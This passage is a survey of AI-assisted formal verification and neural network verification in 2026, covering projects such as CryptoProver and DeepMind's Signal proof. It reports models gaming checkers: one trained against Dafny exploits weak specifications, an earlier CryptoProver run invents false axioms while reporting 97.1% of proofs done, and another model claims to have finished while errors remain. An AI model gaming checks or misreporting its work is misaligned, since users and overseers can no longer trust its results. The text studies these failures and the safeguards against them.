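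Gloeckle's team required real loops instead, and used a second language model to reject programs that relied on such a formula. GPT-5's success rate fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. The team says that without this kind of control or access to the results, it is unclear how much of Harmonic's score reflects progress in writing programs.

The training data may also have included the answers. Solutions to LeetCode problems are common online but Verus proofs for them are rare, so some of the gap between 97.5% for code and 13.8% for proofs may come from memorized code. The vericoding benchmark reduces this risk with 6,174 new or newly translated tasks, though the training data may still include solutions to the translated ones.

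Training a model directly against a checker causes a related problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to error messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more believable improvement.

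### The library behind the "$500 verification of Signal"

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that the Signal messenger uses. They did not verify Signal's protocol, which determines how two phones agree on keys and change them during a conversation. Inc. Russia overstated the result when it reported in 2026 that an AI tool had verified the protocol in half a day for less than $500, a task that had previously taken three specialists five months.

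The CryptoProver system received a library's code, the contracts of its public functions, a collection of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts, and the order in which to prove the modules. The model Claude Fable 5 then wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99, and Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. At one point, the model wrote a false intermediate specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample.

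Sun and colleagues warn against comparing the 11.4 hours directly with the five months, because the five months are calendar time, not hours worked, and CryptoProver started with the contracts, definitions and proof order already in place. The proof covers only functional correctness, so it doesn't show that the cryptography is secure or that an attacker can't learn a key by timing the calculations.

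An earlier version of CryptoProver shows how a model can mislead its users even with a proof checker. It ran for 52 hours, cost $1,452, and reported completing 97.1% of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the model had invented, ten of which were false. One of the false axioms stated that *any* sequence of bytes was the compressed form of *any* point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere.

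The instructions prohibited both shortcuts, but no software enforced the prohibition. Software enforced only the rule against changing the specification under proof, and that rule held throughout. The team therefore added automatic checks for new axioms and broken modules. They also began each module in a fresh session, because all the invented axioms they traced had come from long-running sessions. The same model started afresh and proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

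These safeguards also helped in the final comparison. Running the same model without them or CryptoProver's other tools cost $1,117. The model reported that it had finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained.

A public human proof of curve25519-dalek already existed, so Claude may have seen parts of it in training, although the researchers blocked access to it during the run. Of the model's 196 proof functions, 88 share a name and file with one in the human version, and the other 108 have no counterpart there. The second library they verified, a Rust implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, is a cleaner test because nobody had formally verified it before, although verified versions of the cipher existed in other languages. People wrote the specification from the published standard, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. This was a much smaller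 job, with only 13 items to verify.

Progress on whole projects was rapid in 2026. In May, Tan still described results as weak on a Lean benchmark drawn from the same elliptic-curve library. By August, CryptoProver had completed the library in Verus, though Verus is a different prover and the model was probably much stronger.

### Other real software in 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied a system named AlphaProof Code to the Signal protocol. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the researchers verified the compiled program for Arm processors rather than the source code of Signal's library, so a compiler error would not go undetected. Agents first described in Lean what each processor instruction does. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3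 million to show that the machine instructions follow it.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks. People and models wrote the specifications together, and experts reviewed every one. Agents also flagged 1% of the code for people to examine. As a test, the researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs, and in both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure.

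According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, and it assumes that the low-level cryptography is correct. CryptoProver's result concerns that kind of code, but it uses other tools and specifications, so combining the two would take a further proof. DeepMind did not disclose the cost. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work at Signal made the analysis faster. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind as saying that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

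Models have also saved time on more routine verification. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The proof took 27 working days with AI assistance, against an estimated five to six months without it. This comparison, like Ochem's report that an agent repaired an old SPARK proof in about an hour, relies on an estimate of how long people would have needed.

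*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes translating the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One author directed several coding agents in parallel and completed the main work in about six weeks. The translated part has 149,038 lines of Rocq. The original supplied every theorem and its proof, so this was much easier than verifying a compiler from scratch. The agents still couldn't work independently, because one agent's definition becomes the basis for many others' proofs.

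Most of these projects verified or translated existing software. SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, is an exception. The company's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how its engineers develop new algorithms in Rust and use the tool Aeneas to convert them into a Lean model. They then prove that the model agrees with a formal version of the published standard, and AI agents help them do this for more algorithms.

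Investors expect the method to spread beyond cryptography. The journalist Cade Metz describes several start-ups that want to verify the world's software with AI. Clark Barrett, one of CryptoProver's developers, co-founded one of them, &Truth. But Metz points out that someone must first specify how an application should behave. This is unusually easy in cryptography, because published standards already define precisely what the code must compute.

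### Project size, cost and speed

Verified programs written from a specification alone are still small. Solutions in the vericoding benchmark are typically under 100 lines, and longer ones failed more often. To verify Heapsort, a textbook sorting method, Gloeckle's team first had to divide it into three parts and specify each one. Claude Opus 4.5 then needed 357 subagents to write and prove them. For Quicksort and Mergesort, the system completed two of the three parts but failed on the hardest one.

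Models can verify an entire cryptographic library in large part because Verus checks each module using only the contracts of the others. The developers of curve25519-dalek had also divided their code into sensible modules long before any model worked on it. A model that starts from a single specification has to create this structure itself.

A proof can cost little compared with an engineer's salary, but the cost varies with the model. Claude Opus 4.8 also verified curve25519-dalek, but took 62.3 hours and cost $857. Neither figure includes the time people spent on the contracts, the trusted library and CryptoProver itself.

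Somebody also has to maintain the proofs. Those for Signal's library run to 6.5 million lines, several times the total for seL4, and probably no person will ever read them all. Machine-written proofs are not always longer than human ones, though. CryptoProver's had about half as many lines as the human proof. Sun and colleagues call it a pressing open question whether their proofs will remain maintainable as the library changes. If a model can produce a new proof overnight, developers may not need to repair the old one.

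A correct program can still be slow, as with some choices of m in the integer square root program, so a model that may change the code can make it slower to make the proof easier. Gloeckle and colleagues saw their agent make similar choices. In one task that required moving the elements of an array, it appended them to a new array instead. *Maestro* (2026), another system for writing verified programs in Lean, uses one agent for the code and others for the proof. The coding agent is instructed not to make the program slower merely to simplify the proof, but judging by what happened with CryptoProver, enforcing this probably requires a test of running time.

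Fast code can also require a much longer proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The engine has 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 27 for seL4. The first version had only 45, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added optimisations. CryptoProver kept the original speed by leaving the executable code unchanged, but this requires a fast program to exist already.

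## What can still be wrong after a proof is accepted?

A verified system can still fail if its specification is too weak, if the machine behaves differently from the mathematical model, if the checker has a bug, or if the proof doesn't cover the faulty code. Both programs and neural networks can fail in these ways, but people notice and repair the failures differently.

### Specifications that are too weak

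A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the earlier sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this function, but still allows one that returns a list of zeros. If every element of the output must also occur in the input, a function can still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The usual fix is to require that the output be a permutation of the input, which means that every value occurs equally often in both. For a list of whole numbers, only one output then meets the specification.

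Specifications written by experts can leave similar gaps. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) explains VeriFast, a verifier for C programs that work with linked data in memory, through the example of a function that adds a value to the end of a list. The function's contract requires that the list have no cycles and guarantees that the returned list has none either. It doesn't mention the value, so a function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy it. The contract is still useful, because VeriFast also proves that the function accesses only memory it is allowed to use. Even this limited proof took 34 lines of annotations for 16 lines of code. A reader who saw only the word "verified" would probably expect the proof to cover the added value as well.

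Language models often leave such gaps when they write their own specifications. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 400 tasks in four programming languages. For each task, the model read an English description, wrote a formal specification, and then wrote a program to meet it. A verifier checked the program against that specification. The researchers separately compared the specification with a list of human-written obligations that the model had not seen.

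| Language | Programs verified | Verified, with a specification that covers every obligation | Share of verified programs with a gap in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 56% | 17% | 70% |
| Java | 82% | 47% | 42% |
| Rust | 72% | 49% | 32% |
| Python | 75% | 63% | 15% |

Overall, 71% of the programs passed the verifier, but only about 44% also had a complete specification. In one Python task, the function was supposed to return x if a flag is set and y otherwise. The model's specification covered only the first case, so a function that always returned x would have passed.

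The researchers tested coverage by using an SMT solver to check whether the model's clauses imply each obligation. For preconditions they reversed the test, so the model's precondition had to allow every input that the intended one allows. Otherwise a model could make its proof easy by excluding the difficult inputs, for example by writing a square root program that assumes n = 0.

The scoring may be slightly too strict. In a Rust task that shortens a list by one element, one specification used a single equation to set the new list equal to part of the old one, and it received credit for only two of three obligations. Such an equation normally determines both the length and the contents of the new list, so some obligations counted as missing may be covered in a different form. That probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one in C, where specifications must also describe which parts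 of memory a function may change.

Getting more programs to pass verification doesn't fix weak specifications. When Qian and colleagues let the model DeepSeek V3.2 repair its C programs using the verifier's error messages, the number of verified programs rose from 34 to 60 out of 100. The number of verified programs with complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11, so the number with a gap in the specification almost doubled, from 26 to 49.

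The proposed remedy is to have the model list every requirement first, translate the list into a specification, and check the specification against the description. This raised average coverage of the requirements from 72% to 78%, but the share of verified programs fell from 71% to 66%, probably because fuller specifications are harder to prove. Adding repair raised the share of verified programs to 76%, and 49% of all programs were then both verified and completely specified. For the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, this last figure was only 65.5%.

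### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested on examples before anyone tries to prove a program against it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 164 small programming problems, using the proof assistant Rocq. For each correct pair of input and output, a model had to prove that the specification accepts the pair. For each of ten incorrect pairs, a model judged whether the specification accepts the pair and, if so, tried to prove it. A successful proof for an incorrect pair shows that the specification is too weak. The first sorting specification above would fail this test, because it accepts the empty list as an output for 3, 1, 2.

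Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of six models, wrote specifications that passed for 28% of the problems. Specifications written and reviewed by experts passed the correct examples for only 30% of the problems with the same model doing the proofs, so most of the failures reflect the prover's limits more than flaws in the specifications. Many others came from invalid Rocq syntax. Gemini's specifications compiled for 128 of the problems, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1, the weakest model, compiled for only 13.

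Yang and colleagues found hardly any weak specifications. All 107 specifications that accepted every correct example also passed the test on the incorrect ones. This seems to contradict the results of Qian and colleagues, but here the models were given a working implementation as well as the description, so they didn't have to infer what should happen where the description was vague. The test may also have missed gaps, because it used only ten incorrect outputs per problem. Also, if the judging model wrongly classified a specification as rejecting an example, nobody looked for a proof.

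*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test, without examples, whether a specification determines a program's output. It uses the verifier Dafny to try to prove that any output the specification allows equals the program's output. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, and its postcondition requires only that the result m be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the postcondition also allows 7, so the proof fails. Adding m ≥ b still allows 7. The specification determines the answer only if it also requires m to equal a or b.

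The researchers applied this test to 50 expert-written Dafny programs. An earlier review had found incorrect specifications in five of them, and the test flagged nine more. The researchers could repair only eight of these 14, and one of the repairs is debatable. For a program that swaps the first and last elements of an array, they added the requirement that the array's length stay the same, but the length of a Dafny array cannot change anyway.

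The equivalence test also rejects specifications that are loose on purpose. For example, seL4's abstract specification would fail because it leaves open which thread runs next, so that the developers can improve the scheduler.

A more serious limitation is that a program and its specification can match each other and both be wrong. On the benchmark's new, harder problems, GPT-5 produced matching pairs for 2.65% of the tasks, more than the other two proprietary models tested. Zeng and colleagues found that it often did so by simplifying the program until it no longer solved the original problem. Their second step therefore translates the specification back into English so that the user can decide whether it describes what they wanted. Users are more likely to notice a missing case in two sentences of English than in a page of logic, if the translation is accurate. In a trial, a second model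 rated 83% of the translations as correct.

A model can also weaken a specification while working on something else. Fan and colleagues asked models to add whatever VeriFast needed to verify 303 C functions. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 91% of the source code and 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, so they sometimes changed what was being proved. Only 31.4% of the functions passed verification, and 94% of the errors were specific to this kind of verifier, such as mistakes with its syntax and its rules about memory. Automatically comparing the preconditions and postconditions before and after the model's work would catch any change to their text.

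Nobody expects a full specification for a network that recognises pedestrians, but even a narrow property can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a specification allows each pixel to change by 0.1, on the assumption that brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the network takes values from 0 to 255, the proof covers only changes of up to a tenth of a grey level. A simpler mistake is to write contradictory limits for an input. No input then satisfies the precondition, so a sound verifier can report that the property holds for any network. In both cases, the verifier has worked correctly. Developers can catch the first mistake by including a test image that should violate the property and checking that the verifier reports the violation, and the second by checking that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition.

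### Arithmetic that differs from the model

Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. Even the order of additions can matter. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number that the format can represent is 16,777,218. As a result:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
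- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order depends on the processor and the software library.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range it computes contains the exact result. That range may still not contain the result computed on the deployed machine. For example, if the verifier uses the second order above, it computes a range from 1 to 1 and correctly proves that the exact output is at least 0.5, but a device that uses the first order returns 0.

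In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call the first kind of guarantee theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. They misled every verifier they tested, using networks that detect features of the machine running them, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently as a result. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation to achieve. The networks were designed to deceive, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such a failure. The results matter most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

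For ordinary networks, rounding usually matters only when an output is very close to the limit, and almost all the counterexamples that Manino and colleagues reran as C code still worked. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, though only on CPUs, not GPUs.

Rounding also made it hard to judge the annual network verification competition. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample even if it violated the specification's limits by a small amount. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the claim y ≤ 2 is true as long as both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But if the rules allow an input error of 0.0001, then x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 counts as a counterexample, because it gives y = 2.0002. One tool could prove the claim and another could refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

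For 2026, Ladner and colleagues introduced a stricter rule. They ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of the same software, ignored the output that the tool had reported, and classified the result:

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Within the exact limits | Violates the property | Full points, and the counterexample can refute another tool's proof |
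| Within the exact limits | Violates it only if an error of 0.0001 is allowed | Full points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof |
| Outside the limits, or no violation even with the allowance | – | Counts as incorrect |

In the second case, two tools can still receive full points for contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They acknowledge that the reference run itself uses rounded arithmetic, so a different software version might classify a borderline counterexample differently. The organisers made the results reproducible but couldn't find a definition of a valid counterexample that holds on every machine.

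Ordinary programs have the same problem, as the overflow errors in Java's absolute value and in binary search showed. They are easier to fix because the rules for machine integers are precise and a verifier can include them. The text of a C program also largely determines the order of floating-point operations, unless the programmer allows the compiler to rearrange them. But a network file normally specifies only which products to add, and the library that runs it determines the order.

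### Faulty verifiers

A verifier is itself a program, often a large one that its developers keep changing to make it faster. The 2026 competition counted the following errors in its main track:

| Tool | Properties reported as proven | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
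| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |

The competition's list doesn't include the other five tools, so presumably nobody caught an error in their results. Agate accounts for 84% of the errors, and its developer found that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. This kind of error loses a tool points but is unlikely to endanger anyone, because running the network on a false counterexample exposes it immediately. A false proof is more dangerous and much harder to detect, but the competition's totals count both kinds of error together.

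The totals also miss some false proofs. The organisers reject a proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed when no tool finds one. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox, for example, tries many inputs, searches more closely where the output is near its extremes, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, so they are not proofs even when they are correct. The organisers still credited SobolBox with proving 204 properties, most of which probably do hold, and recorded only two errors of any kind.

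The scoring doesn't entirely discourage guessing either. If a property holds with probability p, guessing that it holds earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 93.75%. Benchmark proposers can raise p above that level by removing every query with an easily found counterexample.

Two of the benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, include queries with known answers, so a tool that claims a proof for a query with a known counterexample must have a bug. But Ladner and colleagues write that they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions, which suggests that the 2026 competition still penalised a false proof only if another tool refuted it.

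### A verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck came second in the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, using mostly the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines established techniques such as bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators describe as "maybe new".

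Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, and the competition recorded no errors for it. Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, an older verifier, which had 58 errors. This comparison counts against the assumption that a verifier written by an AI system must be less reliable than one written by people. It doesn't establish that AI-written verifiers are more reliable, since nnenum's errors may have come from a few bugs or from features added that year.

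Anyone can check Vibecheck's counterexamples by running the network. Its proofs are harder to trust because they depend on all of its code being correct. The other tools attempted most of the same queries and didn't refute any of its proofs. This is good evidence that its proofs are right for the easier queries, where a search would probably have found a counterexample if one existed, but weaker evidence for the hardest ones.

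### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate removes most of the need to trust the verifier. It is a record of a proof that a much simpler program can check. Take the claim y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A certificate could list three cases and, for each one, explain how to add up inequalities that are already known:

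| Case | Starting point | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ < 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each starting point follows from the network, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The checker can also use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier's search cannot lead it to accept a false bound. Slightly wrong multipliers would make the bound looser but still valid.

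Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed a method of this kind for simplex-based verifiers in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. It relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, there are multipliers that prove it. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on generating and checking such proofs.

A certificate needs an entry for each case, so the certificate for a long branch-and-bound search can be enormous. It also doesn't solve the floating-point problem, because the checker confirms a fact about the network in exact arithmetic, not the network with rounding. The competition does not yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues describe getting tools to produce them as a longer-term goal.

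Verification of conventional software is ahead of neural network verification in checking its own results. The software verification competition asks for witnesses on many tasks, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq have a small central program, the kernel, that checks every step of a finished proof. A mistake elsewhere in the system, or in the language model that wrote the proof, therefore leads to a rejected proof instead of a false theorem. Dafny and Verus offer less protection, because their users normally have to trust the SMT solver and the translation of the program into logical formulas.

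Kernels can have bugs too, as the Lean kernel bug of July 2026 showed. A kernel bug is most serious if it allows a proof of a contradiction, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that any given program meets its specification. People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. The risk is greater if a language model makes thousands of attempts and its training rewards every accepted proof. The model that Tan trained against Dafny learned to exploit weak specifications, and a model could learn to exploit a kernel bug in the same way.

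Independent checkers reduce this risk. Lean can export a finished proof in a simple low-level form, which a separately written program can check again. Examples include Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself, and nanoda, written in Rust. Different checkers are unlikely to share the same bug, so a proof that passes all of them is more trustworthy. But they all implement the same logical rules, so a mistake in those rules would affect them all. They also can't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. False axioms, such as the ten that CryptoProver's model generated, are a related danger, because a kernel accepts any axiom the user declares. Users therefore need to check which axioms a proof relies on as well as the checker's result.

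### Code that the proof leaves out

Verified code usually depends on unverified code around it, such as seL4's start-up code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). None was in the verified protocols, which determine how the computers keep their data consistent. Most occurred where the verified code met unverified code, for instance where it sent messages or wrote files.

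One system's proof assumed that the network would not deliver the same message twice, but it could, and the data became inconsistent. In another system, a very large message could crash a server. One project's verification tools could also report success after the prover had crashed, so faulty checkers are not limited to neural network verification.

These results support verification more than they undermine it, because the proofs prevented the kind of bug they were meant to prevent and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code. Knowing where those bugs were helps developers decide what to test. They can duplicate or drop messages, send messages that are too long, or interrupt a write to disk, and check whether the system still behaves correctly.

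Experience with compilers is similar. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers, and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found errors in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof only partly covered at the time. They also found an error in the processor model. Some PowerPC instructions have room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that was too large. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so nobody received a faulty program. In CompCert's verified optimisation steps, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in the other compilers.

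A deployed network also depends on code that the proof leaves out, such as the software that resizes the camera image, rescales its values and interprets the scores. In the competition's object detection benchmark, for example, the property concerns the network's raw output, which gives scores and positions for five candidate boxes in each of 169 regions of the image. A detector normally needs further code to discard duplicates and choose the final boxes, and an error in that code could hide an object that the verified network had found.

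Some proofs use a neural network to model part of the physical world, and they may not hold where that model is inaccurate. A competition benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway replaces the camera with a network that generates images from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Having only four inputs makes verification much easier, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an image with a puddle, the proof doesn't cover a taxiway with one. Another benchmark replaces the equations of motion of a small drone with a network that approximates them. A proof that the drone's controller is stable applies to the real drone only if somebody also shows that the approximation error is small enough.

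In a third benchmark, one network is meant to generate road images with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each image. The verifier checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the two networks' errors cancel out, the proof succeeds even though the vehicle appears at the wrong distance.

Testing these stand-ins is harder than testing the interface of a distributed system. A developer can make a short list of the ways a network connection can fail and try each one, but can't make a comparable list of everything that might appear on a taxiway that an image generator might fail to draw.

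## Can a neural network itself be built to satisfy a property?

Networks come closest to correctness by construction when the arithmetic of their layers guarantees a property whatever the weights are. Training can't break such a property, so nobody has to prove it again afterwards.

| Design | Formula | What holds for any weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) | The outputs are positive and add up to 1 |
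| Non-negative weights | h = max(0, Wx + b), with every weight in W at least 0 | Raising an input never lowers an output |
| Limited layer norms | ‖Wₖ‖ ≤ 1 for every layer | The output never changes by more than the input does |
| Projection | ŷ = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖² | a·ŷ ≤ b |

The simplest case is the softmax from attention layers, whose outputs add up to 1, apart from rounding, because it divides positive numbers by their total. Keeping an output within a range is just as easy. If the last step of a steering network computes 30 · tanh(z), the command stays between −30 and 30 degrees because the hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, though the command can still be wrong for the road ahead.

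### Monotone networks

Widening a database search can't reduce the number of matching rows, so a network that estimates this number should never give a lower estimate for a wider search. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes such networks, and the tools have to check this property after training. Non-negative weights would guarantee it in advance. Suppose x ≤ x′ in every component. If no weight in W is negative, then Wx ≤ Wx′. Adding the same b to both sides preserves the order, and so does applying the ReLU, so the inputs to the next layer are ordered too. As with the refinement rules, each step preserves the property, so the whole network has it.

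This design excludes too much, however. With ReLUs and non-negative weights, the output can only get steeper as an input rises, so no such network can approximate min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a surprisingly simple repair, which is to make all the weights non-positive and use an even number of layers. Each layer reverses the order, and two reversals cancel out. For example,

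min(x, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

has a weight of −1 in both layers. The paper proves that four such layers can approximate any monotone function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead takes maxima of sums with non-negative weights, and then the minimum of the results. Maxima and minima preserve order too, and this design can also approximate any monotone function. Neither design therefore has to lose accuracy if the task really is monotone, though training may still fail to find good weights.

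### Limiting how fast the output changes

A network f has the Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here the bars stand for Euclidean length. The norm ‖W‖ of a layer's weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so L is at most the product of the layers' norms. If every norm is at most 1, then L is also at most 1.

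This gives a robustness proof almost for free. If the top score beats the next by a margin m, then no change to the input shorter than

R = m / (√2 · L)

can alter the label. The √2 appears because a change of length d in the list of scores can change the difference between two of them by at most √2 · d. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.6, R is about 0.42. As Brau and colleagues point out, computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, whereas branch and bound may need many minutes.

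The product of the norms can be larger than the true constant. The two layers of the absolute-value network from the first section each have a norm of √2, which gives L ≤ 2. The absolute value never changes faster than its input, so the true constant is 1. The product is larger because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never active together. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so designers use an upper limit, which gives a smaller radius than the exact constant would.

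A small L does not guarantee a large certified radius R. Dividing all scores by 10 divides both L and the margin by 10, so R stays the same. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a limit on L of 10.3 instead of 140.6, with accuracy rising from 96.5% to 97.8%. But the training loss doubled, which suggests that the margins also shrank, so R probably grew by less than these limits imply.

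On harder images, the constraint substantially reduces accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs with ten labels. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of them correctly. Among the earlier Lipschitz networks that *LipNeXt* lists, one with 136 million parameters classifies 71.6% correctly and has a certificate for 49.0% at a length of 108/255, or about 0.42. On photographs with 200 possible labels, another network classifies 41.2% correctly and has a certificate for only 12.1% at the same length. *LipNeXt* itself does better than these networks on nearly every measure, but it does not exceed the 49.0%.

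### Projecting the output onto an allowed set

A final layer can also correct the output directly. If the rule is a·y ≤ b, the formula in the table leaves y unchanged when it already satisfies the rule, and otherwise moves it to the nearest point that does. The dot product of a and the corrected output is a·y − max(0, a·y − b), which is the smaller of a·y and b, so the rule always holds.

If the property is an equation, we leave out the maximum. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses a projection of this kind to make traffic predictions satisfy flow conservation, which means that as many cars leave a junction as enter it. Suppose a network predicts that 100 cars enter and that 60 and 46 leave by two exits. The projection spreads the excess of 6 evenly over the three predictions, giving 102 cars entering and 58 and 44 leaving. These predictions satisfy flow conservation,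 but all three may still be wrong.

If the true answer obeys the rules and the allowed set has no holes or dents, moving the output to the nearest allowed point either brings it closer to the truth overall or leaves it unchanged. For example, if the true flows were 104, 60 and 44, the correction would reduce the squared error from 20 to 8.

Recent work extends projection to more complicated rules:

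- *CAffNet* (2026) allows any number of linear rules that depend on the input, even more rules than outputs, and can still approximate any function that obeys them.
- *ShardNet* (2026) allows a choice between separate safe sets, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.
- *HardNet++* handles curved limits, for which an exact projection is often unavailable. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, adjust the output repeatedly until it meets the limits to within any chosen tolerance, provided that certain regularity conditions hold.

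All of these methods work only if every input has at least one allowed output. If a car is already too close to a wall to stop, there is no safe command for a projection to return.

Projection can also make training harder. Suppose the limit is 10, the right answer is 8 and the raw output is 12. The layer returns 10, and it would also return 10 for 11.9 or 12.1. Small changes to the weights therefore don't affect the result, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust them. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), little is known about how far such networks end up from the best possible solution, particularly when the layer changes the raw output a lot.

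### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Certified training doesn't guarantee anything by itself. It changes the weights so that a verifier will succeed more often later.

Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer on the training examples. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst altered image that an attack finds. The attack may miss a worse one, so this loss can underestimate the true worst case. Certified training instead overestimates the worst case by computing interval bounds on the scores. For each image, it computes the usual loss from the lower bound on the right label's score and the upper bound on every other label's score.

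Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. One network has the margin 10x₁ − 10x₂ and another has the margin x₁. Both margins equal 1, so the two networks have the same loss in ordinary training. But if each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the first margin can fall to −1 and the second only to 0.9, so the second network has a much lower loss in certified training. Some useful features, such as the texture of fur, probably consist of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which helps to explain why certified training lowers accuracy.

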